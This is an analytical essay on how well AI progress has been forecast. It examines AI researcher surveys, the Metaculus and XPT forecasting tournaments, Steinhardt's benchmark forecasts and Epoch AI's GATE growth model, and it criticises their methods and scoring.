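| Tasks with a requested date | 32 | 22 | 32 | 39 |

The respondents had all published recently at leading AI venues. The first three surveys drew on two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and the 2023 survey added three more conferences and a journal. Each person saw only a few tasks, so each task had far fewer respondents than the survey as a whole. The number per task was as low as 24 in 2016, about 36 on average in 2019 and about 250 in 2023.

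### From three answers to one date

For each milestone, respondents gave three points on a probability curve. A random half received *fixed probabilities* and estimated how many years it would take for the chance that the milestone had been reached to rise to 10, 50 and 90 percent. The other half received *fixed years* and estimated the chance that it would be reached within, say, 10, 20 and 50 years.

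The researchers then fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three answers. They chose its two parameters, shape and scale, to minimize the squared gaps between the curve and the answers. The curve starts at zero and always rises towards 100 percent, so it can't represent the belief that a task may never be possible.

The two teams pooled these curves differently. Grace and colleagues averaged everyone's probabilities for each future year and reported the year in which the average crossed 50 percent. Zhang and colleagues took the median shape and, separately, the median scale, and drew a single curve from those two values. They had registered a plan to average, but switched because earlier research suggested that medians give more accurate forecasts and are less sensitive to outliers.

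The choice of how to combine respondents' answers can move a date by years. One task was to beat professional game testers at every Atari game. In 2016 the median respondent gave a 50 percent chance of this happening by 2026, whichever form of the question they received. Averaging respondents' probability curves puts the 50 percent point in 2025. A curve built from the median shape and median scale parameters puts it in late 2033, well after the typical answer, because the two medians can come from different respondents' curves.

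Two summaries of the same forecasts can show opposite trends. Zhang and colleagues report that researchers surveyed in 2019 expected machines to do 13 of the 18 tasks included in both surveys earlier than researchers surveyed in 2016 did. In the paper's table of averaged forecasts, however, only 7 of the 18 dates moved earlier.

### Framing effects

The forecasts depended heavily on the form of the question. In 2023, respondents forecast when unaided machines would "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The 50 percent point was 17 years away for respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years, and 34 years away for those who were given years and asked for probabilities. The published date of 2047 combines both groups. The 2019 survey shows the same pattern. In a regression on the logarithm of the waiting time, fixed probabilities have a coefficient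 of −0.57, which means a wait about 43 percent shorter than with fixed years. The paper reports 57 percent, apparently because the coefficient was read as a percentage. Nobody knows which form gives better forecasts, so the organisers combine the two.

Asking about "occupations" instead of "tasks" had a much larger effect. Other respondents in 2023 forecast when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and their pooled date was 2116, 69 years after the date for all tasks. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every job, or nearly. Grace and colleagues can't fully explain the gap, which exceeded 60 years in all three of their surveys, but they point to differences in what came before the final question. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and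 AI researchers, and then named a job that they thought would be among the last to be automated. Only the respondents asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

Thinking of a hard case first may well lead respondents to give a later date. Whatever the cause, AI researchers gave two different answers to almost the same question, and quoting 2047 as "what AI researchers expect" leaves one of them out.

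### How the dates moved

| | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| All tasks, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| All occupations, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| All occupations, 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The 50 percent date for all tasks barely changed in six years, then moved 13 years earlier in just over a year, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. Zhang's team also got 2060 in 2019, though with an easier definition (over 90 percent of economically relevant tasks) and the other way of pooling answers. They re-asked the original question of people who had answered it in 2016. Among the 49 whose answers they could match, the date moved from 2062 to 2076. With so few people that shift could be chance, but it gives no evidence that individual researchers had begun to expect faster progress by 2019.

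Forecast dates for single tasks moved less. Between 2022 and 2023 they moved earlier by one year on average, with 21 of 32 tasks moving earlier and 11 later. Compared with 2016, however, the dates were later for 15 of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues could compare. The later dates may be partly an artefact of the survey, because the organisers kept every old task on the list, including poker, at which AI had already beaten top professionals. A respondent who had missed that news could again name a date a few years ahead.

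### Counting the milestones that arrived

To test the forecasts, Zhang and colleagues simulated how many tasks AI would reach by 1 January 2022 if the forecasts were right. They took the probability of AI reaching each task by that date from the task's pooled curve, randomly marked the task as reached or not with that probability, and counted the tasks reached. They repeated this 10,000 times for each survey to get the range of expected totals.

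The 2016 forecasts implied that 3.92 milestones would be met on average, with 95 percent of the simulated totals between one and seven. The authors counted two. Pluribus, a system from Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University, beat top players at Texas hold 'em poker in July 2019, and DeepMind's Agent57 passed the human benchmark on the Atari games in March 2020. The 2019 forecasts implied an average of 1.65 milestones, with a range of zero to four, and the authors counted one, the Atari games.

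The paper gives one-sided p-values of 0.95 for the 2016 survey and 0.84 for 2019. Each is the share of simulated totals at least as large as the real one, and a high value does not mean that the forecasts were accurate. In 95 percent of the simulations for 2016, AI reached two or more milestones, so the real total of two was near the bottom of the range. Fewer milestones arrived than the researchers had forecast, which suggests that their dates were too early. If AI had progressed faster than forecast, the p-values would have been close to zero.

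This complicates the common view that AI researchers underestimated the pace of progress, but the evidence that they overestimated it is weak. The paper doesn't give the share of draws with two milestones or fewer, which is the relevant figure for 2016. Interpolating in its tables puts that share at roughly 18 percent, and the matching share for 2019 (one milestone or none) at nearly half. Neither is low enough to make the error statistically significant.

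The result also depends on choices made in the analysis. If the curves are averaged, as originally planned, the same interpolation gives about seven expected milestones for 2016. The chance of two or fewer would then be only around 1 percent, and the forecasts would look clearly too early.

A more generous count has the opposite effect. The 2016 question was when a task would be *feasible*, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to, but Zhang's team counted only demonstrated results. They acknowledged that language models might already be able to write a good history essay or read a text aloud like an actor, but knew of nobody who had tested them on those milestones. OpenAI's Codex was writing short Python functions from descriptions in 2021, and "write simple Python code" was on both lists. Adding that task raises the totals to three for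 2016 and two for 2019, which is more than the 1.65 expected.

The simulation also treats the tasks as independent. Allowing for common causes would widen the range of plausible totals and weaken the test further.

### What became of the tasks

The years since 2022 are more informative about the forecasts than the count is. The table gives the year when the averaged forecast reached 50 percent.

| Task | 2016 survey | 2019 survey | Outcome |
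|---|---|---|---|
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2025 | 2023 | March 2020 |
| Beat the best humans at new levels of Angry Birds | 2019 | 2021 | Not by mid-2022 |
| Write simple Python code, such as a sorting function | 2024 | 2027 | About 2021 |
| Find a serious flaw in widely used software | Not asked | 2025 | November 2024 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | 2031 | November 2025 |
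| Prove theorems worthy of top journals, and choose which to prove | 2059 | 2041 | October 2026, in part |

The researchers' forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam exam, where the top human score was 90. This was about 25 years earlier than the researchers surveyed in 2016 had forecast, and six years earlier than those surveyed in 2019 had.

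In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. People supplied the problems, so a strict judge could say that the model did not choose what to prove. The release also comes close to achieving a task that the organisers added in 2023, solving one problem from a list of long-standing open ones without further human help. Respondents that year expected AI to do this about 20 years after it wrote a bestselling novel.

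The forecast for finding software flaws was almost exact. In November 2024 Google announced that its AI agent Big Sleep had found an exploitable memory error in SQLite, a widely used database engine.

Forecasts for some games and physical tasks were too early. The game Angry Birds had the earliest date in both surveys, but AI had not beaten the best humans when Zhang and colleagues published in 2022. They note that academic laboratories, which usually have less computing power, had won the game's AI competition in most years, and suggest that perhaps no large organisation had put effort into it. In the 2016 survey, the averaged date for folding laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant was 2022, but the robots in company demonstrations in 2024 and 2025 were much slower than people.

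Researchers' forecasts were far too late for mathematics, where laboratories later invested heavily, and too early for folding laundry, which needs a robot, and for Angry Birds, which may have attracted little effort. To forecast accurately, a respondent in 2016 would have had to predict which problems companies would work on, as well as how hard each problem was.

Forecasts made closer to the event were usually more accurate, as with the Atari games, the Putnam competition and theorem-proving. The Python task is an exception, since its forecast date moved from 2024 to 2027, while the correct date was about 2021. Some of that shift may be due to the wording, because respondents in 2019 forecast when somebody would achieve a task and make it public, which can happen later than when the task becomes feasible.

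Several tasks can't be resolved as written:

- **Telephone banking** must match human operators "without annoying customers more than humans", but no agreed measure of annoyance exists.
- **Explaining moves in a computer game** must feel "concise and complete to a layman", which depends on the layman.
- **Answering questions that have no definite answer** only requires "good answers", with no rule for judging them.
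- **A hit song or bestselling novel** only had to be "good enough" for the charts in the 2016 wording. Zhang's team required the song or book actually to get there, which anyone can check, but sales also depend on marketing and on whether buyers mind that a machine made it.

Even when a task has a clear test, it can be hard to judge whether the task is "feasible". If no well-funded laboratory tries to win at Angry Birds, nobody can say whether one could have done so within a year. The 2016 poker task was to play well enough to win the World Series of Poker. Pluribus never entered that tournament, so Zhang's team accepted its victories over leading professionals instead.

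### How much weight the surveys deserve

No other source covers so many researchers and tasks over so long a period. Grace's team repeated much of the wording between surveys, so readers can see how opinion changed. The shift in the forecast from 2060 to 2047 is too large to be explained by a new sample, and in 2023 respondents from NeurIPS and ICML gave much the same answers as those from the added venues. Each forecast also has three points, so a proper scoring rule can be applied to the whole curve.

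But respondents had no reason to work hard at accuracy. Those in 2023 received $50 or an equivalent regardless of their answers, and the organisers estimated that the median respondent took 16 minutes to complete the whole survey. Only 7.6 percent said they had thought "a great deal" about when machines would surpass people at all tasks. Unlike superforecasters, they had no record of accurate forecasts.

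Most people the organisers contacted never replied. In 2023 researchers in industry were 61 percent as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and those with at least 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely to reply as the average. Grace and colleagues found no sign that this caused a large bias, since most of the traits they could check had little connection with the dates people gave. Region was an exception. In 2016 the pooled forecast for when machines would do all tasks was 30 years away among people who had been undergraduates in Asia and 74 years away among those who had been undergraduates in North America, so a different mix of replies could have moved the overall date considerably. The organisers also couldn't check whether people at the leading companies knew of unpublished results that would have changed their answers.

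The framing effects seem a more serious weakness than non-response, because a larger sample would not reduce them. The surveys are better evidence of how opinion moved than of when a milestone will arrive. They are also infrequent. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still described the 2023 survey as the most recent large one. Newer projects such as the LEAP panel, which questions the same experts repeatedly, are meant to shorten the gap between rounds.

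## Two forecasting tournaments on AI progress, scored

Unlike the surveys of AI researchers, forecasting tournaments reward accuracy. They also let people revise their forecasts as news arrives. Two large tournaments on AI now have enough known outcomes to score. Metaculus opened its AI Progress Tournament in December 2020, and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) in 2022. Forecasters in both underestimated progress on benchmarks, but the Metaculus forecasters overestimated progress on several other measures of AI.

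### The Metaculus AI Progress Tournament

Open Philanthropy, a US foundation now called Coefficient Giving, commissioned the tournament and agreed to pay Hypermind, another forecasting company, $121,124 to collaborate on it. Metaculus planned three rounds of about 30 questions each, on the state of AI 6, 12 and 24 months after the round opened. Contestants had two months to forecast in each round. Those with the best time-averaged scores shared $43,500, and an essay contest on the future of AI offered another $6,500.

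The questions fell into four groups: benchmark scores, computing hardware, the number of new papers in particular fields, and economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had resolved unambiguously. For each of these, Prieto calculated the log score of the Metaculus aggregate at the time the question closed.

The average was 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all resolved Metaculus questions with numerical answers. A uniform forecast, which spreads its probability evenly over the range that the question allows, scores zero. If the logarithms are natural, the tournament forecasts typically gave the true value about twice the probability density that a uniform forecast would, and forecasts in the wider Metaculus set gave it nearly nine times as much. About 70 percent of the tournament forecasts beat the uniform one.

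This comparison may be unfair to the tournament. A uniform forecast is easy to beat when a question allows a very wide range. Making the range 4.3 times as wide raises the score of an unchanged forecast by about 1.47, which is the whole difference between the two averages. The tournament's questions also closed unusually long before they resolved.

Metaculus made a related point about yes-or-no questions in *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record*, after a critic called its performance on them, a Brier score of 0.207, "near chance". Even someone who knows the exact probability of an event expects a score worse than 0.207 if that probability is between about 30 and 70 percent.

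Still, the forecasts were not impressive despite the prize money. On an earlier set of AI questions, from late 2019 and early 2020, a mix of top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts averaged 1.766. The difference could be luck, since only 11 numerical questions from that set had resolved, or those questions may have been easier.

To look for bias, Prieto checked how evenly the true values were spread over the percentiles of the forecasts, reversing the scale for questions where a lower number meant faster progress. Prieto found no sign of bias over all the questions. But with 69 questions, the test detects a problem only if the share of outcomes below some percentile is off by about 16 percentage points or more. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out.

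That seems to have happened here. Benchmark scores came in higher than forecast, while hardware measures and publication counts came in lower. Economic indicators were also slightly lower, though that difference could be due to chance. When progress fell short of the median forecast, it usually fell below the 10th percentile too. With well-calibrated forecasts, that would happen in only one in five such cases.

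Prieto raises one possible explanation, that AI improves quickly on well-defined tests while attention and practical effects lag behind, but has doubts about the evidence. Some hardware questions were about the TOP500 list of supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations. Some of the fastest had no graphics processors, the chips that most AI training uses. Counts of new papers over six months may depend more on conference schedules than on the growth of a field. Most of the forecasts also came due before ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared or very soon after. A general fall in technology shares would have made most of the economic forecasts look too optimistic at once.

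### Accuracy and lead time

Prieto also tested whether forecasts scored worse when a question closed long before it resolved. A regression of the log score on the time between closing and resolution showed no effect, with or without adjusting for the question's subject. This is only weak evidence that forecasts of AI are as good two years ahead as six months ahead.

The 95 percent confidence interval for the slope is −0.002 to 0.002. The slope must be measured per day, because 69 scores as scattered as these could not give such a narrow interval per month or per year. A loss of 0.002 a day adds up to about 0.7 over a year, as much as the forecasters' average lead over a uniform forecast. The data are therefore consistent with either no loss of accuracy or a severe loss.

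The regression also includes each question only once, at closing, so Prieto was comparing questions that closed a few months before resolution with different questions that closed up to about two years before. If the questions with long gaps happened to be easier, that would hide a real effect of lead time. Measuring how accuracy changes as resolution approaches requires scoring the same question at several dates.

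The scale of the scores can also hide a loss of accuracy. Question writers tend to allow a wider range of answers for more distant dates. If the range and the forecasters' errors both double, the score relative to a uniform forecast stays the same, although the forecast is half as precise.

Finally, most of the longest-range questions are missing from the scores, because some concerned dates more than six years away. Their scores will be hard to interpret even when they resolve, because Metaculus did not count questions that resolved after the prizes were awarded in its ranking. Contestants had to answer these questions to qualify, but a careless answer was enough.

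### Steinhardt's benchmark forecasts

A smaller contest, held between the two tournaments, shows how large errors in forecasting a benchmark score can be. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts on Hypermind for four benchmarks, with a prize pool of $5,000 for each question. The benchmarks included MATH, a set of competition problems that Steinhardt's group had published, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from high-school to professional level. The best scores at the time were 6.9 percent on MATH and about 44 percent on MMLU.

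The forecasters' central estimates for 30 June 2022 were 12.7 percent on MATH and 57.1 percent on MMLU. The actual results were 50.3 and 68 percent, both far out in the tails of the forecast distributions, as Steinhardt (2022) reports in *AI forecasting one year in*. Progress was also somewhat faster than forecast on a video benchmark, but somewhat slower on the fourth benchmark, which tests whether image classifiers can withstand deliberately misleading changes to pictures.

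The misses were partly due to Hypermind's software, which limited how wide some distributions could be. Eli Lifland, who took part, estimated a 40 percent chance that a wider distribution would have brought the MMLU result inside his 90 percent interval. He thought the MATH result would very likely still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, whose software had no such limit. Samotsvety gave only about a 25 percent chance that the MATH score would be above 50.3 percent in 2026, four years later.

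Timing also contributed to the size of the MATH error. Google's model Minerva, which scored the 50.3 percent, came out on the day the question resolved. The previous record was about 7 percent, so if the question had resolved a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7 percent would have been slightly too high. The forecasters failed to foresee how soon such a model would arrive, but a score on a single date is a poor measure of how wrong they were.

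Forecasts for the following year were better. On 17 July 2022, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. The results, 69.6 percent on MATH and 86.4 percent on MMLU, fell at his 41st and 66th percentiles. Steinhardt (2023) judges in *AI forecasting two years in* that the Metaculus aggregate from the same day did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters had four more weeks of information. Their MATH forecast was good, but the MMLU result was again far outside their distribution. At one point their median for MMLU was 72.5 percent, although Steinhardt calculated that combining the methods of two existing models would already give about 74 percent.

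Different resolution rules could have changed the MATH result by more than many of the forecasters' errors. The paper that set the record also described a method that scored roughly ten points higher, but it did not count because it used training data that the rules excluded. Soon afterwards, GPT-4 reached 84.3 percent by writing and running code. Readers disagreed about whether this kind of result could count, because the ban on calculators may not have been in every version of the question.

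In his 2022 post, Steinhardt thought that most machine-learning researchers would have done even worse than the Hypermind forecasters, based on his own expectations and informal conversations. In his post a year later, he thought that experts did well when they made formal forecasts with some money at stake. This is a reason to expect better forecasts from experts in a tournament than in a 16-minute survey, but the evidence comes from few people and two benchmarks.

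### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The XPT ran from June to October 2022 and covered AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. It had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, of whom 32 specialised in AI and the rest in other risks or in long-run risks generally. Hadshar's post on the AI results, written with FRI, gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. But a table in the post lists 88 superforecasters answering a single question, so there cannot have been only 80.

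FRI recruited experts by approaching laboratories, university departments and organisations that work on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival), and by advertising on blogs and Twitter, so the experts were not a random sample of their fields. About 42 percent of the experts, but only 9 percent of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI. About half of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

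Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams to discuss the questions and write up their reasons. Superforecasters and experts exchanged arguments only in the later stages. FRI wanted to see whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, so it gave prizes for good rationales as well as accuracy.

Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to award a prize, so FRI used *reciprocal scoring* for dates after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what other experts and superforecasters would say. More accurate predictions of those answers earned higher rewards. This method produces a score immediately, but it directly measures knowledge of other people's opinions.

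By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual results on three benchmarks, presumably the probabilities of scores at least that high. QuALITY tests comprehension of long texts.

| Benchmark | Superforecasters | AI experts |
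|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Both groups also gave a low probability to an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

The experts were somewhat too cautious on these three benchmarks. The results fell between about the 56th and 79th percentiles of their forecasts, where a good share of outcomes should fall even for a perfectly calibrated forecaster. For the superforecasters, the results fell between the 80th and 93rd percentiles. One result in that range would be mildly surprising, and three would be a serious failure if the benchmarks were independent. But progress in language models drove all three results, so they are weaker evidence of poor forecasting than three independent misses would be.

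The same dependence weakens the case for the experts. They gave each result between 2 and 3.5 times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the three ratios would favour the experts by a factor of about 17, but if the benchmarks amount to a single observation, the factor is closer to 2.6.

The experts may also have had more recent information. Minerva appeared around the time the initial forecasts were due, and superforecasters had clearly not accounted for it. Their initial 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55 percent, barely above what Minerva had already scored. They raised their forecasts later in the tournament. One participant in both the XPT and the Hypermind contest had even learned GPT-4's MMLU result many months before the model's release, and so skipped that question.

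### Experts, superforecasters and simple rules

Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the distance between the median forecaster and one at the 57th percentile, and the difference was not statistically significant. Experts and superforecasters both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

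Questions about climate technology help explain how the experts' lead on AI could disappear. Superforecasters and climate experts both overestimated progress on these questions, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

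In both fields, the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. The AI experts may have understood their subject better, or they may have shared a common optimism about their own field at a time when AI happened to progress fast enough to justify it. The benchmark results don't show which explanation is right, and with only nine climate experts in the tournament, the comparison is only suggestive.

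Combining forecasts helped more than choosing between the two kinds of forecaster. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual, which would put it near the 84th percentile. Individual errors often go in different directions and largely cancel, but shared errors remain, so the median will be too low if nearly all the forecasts are. Adding more people has limited value. In the Metaculus tournament, Prieto found no relationship between a question's score and its number of forecasters, which ranged from 25 to 100.

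Individual XPT participants did not beat simple forecasts that assumed either no change or a continuation of the recent trend. There was weak evidence that the median forecast beat the no-change assumption, and no evidence that it beat the trend. FRI attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that moved slowly. For such questions, forecasters should start from these simple forecasts and have a good reason for departing from them.

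Benchmarks whose scores jump are a harder test for those rules. In July 2022, a "no change" forecast for MATH would have been 50.3 percent, which was 19 points too low within a year. Extending the previous year's 43-point rise in a straight line would have put the score above 100 percent before the end of 2023, so a trend forecast needs a rule for slowing down near the maximum, and the forecaster has to use judgment to choose it. The overall success of simple rules in the XPT is therefore weak evidence that they would have won on the AI benchmarks.

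### Errors outside the benchmarks

The Metaculus results on hardware, publications and economic indicators count against the claim that forecasters underestimate AI in general, as does the slow progress on misleading images in Steinhardt's contest. Some commentators may have meant this when they drew sweeping conclusions after the XPT results came out. For example, the headline of QOSHE's *A tournament tried to test how well experts could forecast AI progress* (2025) continues with "They were all wrong."

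Metaculus forecasters overestimated progress in computing hardware, but XPT participants appear to have underestimated spending on training runs. Their median forecasts for the cost of the largest training run by the end of 2024 were $35 million among superforecasters and $60 million among experts of all kinds. Hadshar notes in *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* that Epoch AI's estimate for 2023 was already $60 million. Hadshar then puts the XPT forecasts into Epoch's Direct Approach model, which extrapolates past trends to estimate when AI will transform the economy.

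Their forecasts for 2030 look worse. Both groups expected the most expensive training run that year to cost about $100 million to $180 million. Cotra and the journalist Kelsey Piper objected in 2023, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, that the largest run would probably cost more than $1 billion by 2025. The 2030 question is still open, but given what companies now spend on data centres and chips, forecasts that low have little chance of being right.

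To explain these figures, some participants noted in their teams' written rationales that the cost of the largest runs seemed to have been stuck near $10 million for several years. Others pointed to cost-cutting at Meta and Google or to a shortage of training text. DeepMind's Chinchilla work also suggested that developers had been making models too large for the available data. These were sensible readings of the recent past, but participants did not foresee how much more companies would soon be willing to pay. Discussion seems to have made the forecasts worse overall. Experts started with much higher forecasts than superforecasters, then lowered them by more than superforecasters raised theirs.

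Forecasters can underestimate spending and overestimate hardware progress at the same time, because spending and the price of computation are separate terms in the formula for effective compute. A forecast of total computation that combined both errors might have been about right, since they would offset each other.

Benchmark records also differ from most of the other measures because they can't fall, and a single result from anywhere can raise them, as Minerva's did on MATH. The number of papers in a field and the value of technology shares can both go down, and each depends on many separate decisions. Researchers also tend to build new benchmarks from tasks that current systems fail, which leaves a lot of room for improvement. Forecasts of benchmark records therefore need a long upper tail, which those made in 2021 and 2022 often lacked.

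The tournaments support a narrower claim, that forecasters in those years underestimated how quickly language models would improve on hard tests. The economic questions that would challenge a broader one come mostly from before AI products earned much money, so forecasters today could either overestimate or underestimate adoption.

### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

FRI also wanted to know whether accurate short-run forecasters hold different views about the distant future. The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction (defined as a population below 5,000) by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. If the more accurate participants had clearly favored one group's view, that would have been some reason to trust it.

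The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

Forecasting skill may still matter for long-run questions despite this result. With 169 participants, a correlation must exceed about 0.15 to be statistically significant, and luck has a large effect on scores from 38 partly related questions. If skill accounted for a quarter of the variation in those scores, a true correlation of 0.3 would show up as only 0.15.

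The finding weakens one argument for low estimates of the risk. Participants with high reciprocal scores tended to see less danger, and the top fifth of superforecasters on that measure put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088 percent. Hadshar noted that their forecasts would deserve more weight if reciprocal scores tracked accuracy. But superforecasters scored higher because they predicted other superforecasters well, and they are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts. When FRI could score participants against real events, it found no similar pattern.

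Short-run scores may never settle the dispute for another reason. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that people very worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. If two camps expect much the same over the next few years, the events of those years can't show which is right about 2100. Four months of discussion did not materially move either side. The paper suggests that participants looked for evidence to confirm their views as the risk of being embarrassed by the outcome became more remote.

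More XPT questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and AI experts 9 percent.

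## Models that run from investment to automation

Forecasters in the XPT expected spending on the largest training runs to grow more slowly than it did. In a causal economic model, an error like that shifts every later date the model predicts, because the rest of the calculation depends on spending. One of the most detailed such models is GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous), which the research organisation Epoch AI released in March 2025 and described in *GATE* (2025).

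GATE models a feedback loop. Investment in hardware and research increases effective compute, which lets AI systems do more of the tasks that people are paid for. This raises output, and part of the extra output funds more investment. Each year an imaginary *social planner* divides the world's output between consumption, computing hardware, hardware research, software research and ordinary capital such as buildings, to maximise a typical household's long-run welfare. By default, the planner knows in advance how quickly automation will follow from investment.

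### From investment to effective compute

GATE counts computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary arithmetic steps of a computer. Let *Q* be the world's stock of AI hardware, in FLOP per year, and *H* the FLOP per year that a dollar of hardware provides. The stock changes according to

$$\frac{dQ}{dt} = H\,I_q - 0.3\,Q,$$

where *I*_q is the value of the new hardware and 30 percent of the old stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year. Effective compute is *Q* times software efficiency *S*, which is 1 in 2025. Better software improves every chip already installed, while better hardware designs only improve new chips.

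Research raises both kinds of efficiency. For software,

$$\frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt} = \theta\, S^{-\phi} R^{\lambda},$$

where *R* is annual research spending and θ a constant fitted to recent growth. With the default values, λ = 0.14 and φ = 0.32, doubling research spending speeds up progress by only 10 percent, and each doubling of efficiency slows it by 20 percent because the easier ideas have gone. Progress also slows as efficiency approaches a ceiling. That ceiling is largely a guess, and the paper gives its default as a 10,000-fold improvement in one place and 100,000-fold in another.

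The most important friction is the cost of expanding quickly, when chip factories and their suppliers can't keep up. To install hardware worth *I*_q, the planner must spend

$$I_Q = \frac{Q}{\chi a H}\left[\left(\frac{a H I_q}{Q} + 1\right)^{\chi} - 1\right],$$

with χ = 4 and *a* = 2 years by default. If the stock grows slowly, a dollar buys almost a dollar's worth of hardware. If it grows very fast, doubling the amount of new hardware costs nearly 16 times as much.

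### From effective compute to output

The planner uses some effective compute to train AI systems and the rest to run them. Extra computation while a system runs can partly make up for less training. By default, running a system with up to 100,000 times as much computation has the same effect on its abilities as about 300 times as much training. Let *C\** be the training computation of the largest system, adjusted for this effect. The share of tasks that AI can do is then

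$$f = 0.1 + 0.9 \times \frac{\log C^{*} - \log C_{\text{low}}}{\log C_{\text{full}} - \log C_{\text{low}}}$$

between two thresholds. Below *C*_low, AI can do only the 10 percent of tasks that the model treats as already automated. Above *C*_full, it can do them all. The default for *C*_full is 10^36.5 FLOP, and the other settings put *C*_low near 10^30.6, so each tenfold increase between the two automates another 15 percent of tasks. The largest training run at the start of the simulation, with the adjustment, is about 230 times too small to reach *C*_low.

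For each automated task, the number of "digital workers" is the computation assigned to the task divided by the computation that one worker's output requires. Output is

$$Y = A\,K^{0.35}\,W^{0.65}, \qquad W = \left(\int_0^1 w_i^{\rho}\,di\right)^{1/\rho},$$

where *A* is a constant, *K* is ordinary capital and *w*_i is the combined number of people and digital workers on task *i*. The parameter ρ determines how badly a shortage of work on some tasks holds back the whole economy. Its default is −0.65, which means that plentiful work on one task can't fully replace work on another.

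Suppose AI supplies unlimited work on 30 percent of the tasks that people used to do, and the displaced workers move to the other 70 percent. With the default ρ and no new capital, output rises by 80 percent. If the displaced workers stop working instead, it rises by 43 percent. With ρ at −5, the strictest value in Epoch's range, the gains fall to 32 and 5 percent respectively. Partial automation can therefore cause very fast growth if it happens within a few years, but the gain depends heavily on ρ and on whether workers can change jobs.

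Users can switch on three more frictions. The first makes the planner undervalue research, as a company does when competitors benefit from its discoveries. The second makes the planner unsure how far automation can go, and the third stops displaced workers from moving to other tasks.

### GATE's numbers against events

With default settings, the planner invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24 percent of world output. That is 125 times the model's starting figure of $200 billion a year, which is based on what major AI companies spent in 2024. All of Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion data-centre project, would equal 2 percent of the planner's investment that year.

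Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, tried to explain the difference. Making the planner undervalue research barely changed the model's investment for 2025. Adding a 50 percent chance that automation would stop at 30 percent of tasks reduced it to about 15 percent of world output, still far above actual investment. They suggest other possible causes, including expected regulation, the cost of robots and investors' conformism, but also treat the result as some evidence that the world is investing too little. The gap seems to be better evidence that the model's numbers are wrong. A planner who knows, as investors don't, that full automation is achievable will spend enormous sums to reach it sooner.

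GATE's compute growth is harder to check, but the error is probably much smaller than the error in dollars, because rapid expansion is so expensive. If the starting stock is the 10^28 FLOP a year that the paper allots to running AI systems, 125 times the spending buys only a little over four times as much new hardware. GATE may even underestimate software progress. Its software efficiency initially grows 70 percent a year, while a common estimate from Epoch's data is that efficiency triples each year.

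The most widely quoted output is world economic growth of 23 percent in 2027, compared with a recent average of about 3 percent. Potlogea and Ho themselves call the figure extremely unlikely, and the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin put the chance at around one in a thousand in their podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*. Although 2027 hasn't begun, the forecast already looks wrong because it depends on trillions of dollars of investment that nobody made.

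Ordinary growth in 2027 would not settle the dispute over how much AI will raise growth in the longer run. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) lists a growth effect of 30 percent for GATE, compared with 0.25 to 0.6 percent from the OECD and 0.29 percent from the European Central Bank. With all three extra frictions turned on, GATE still gives growth of 12 percent a year when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, a result that has not yet been tested in any economy.

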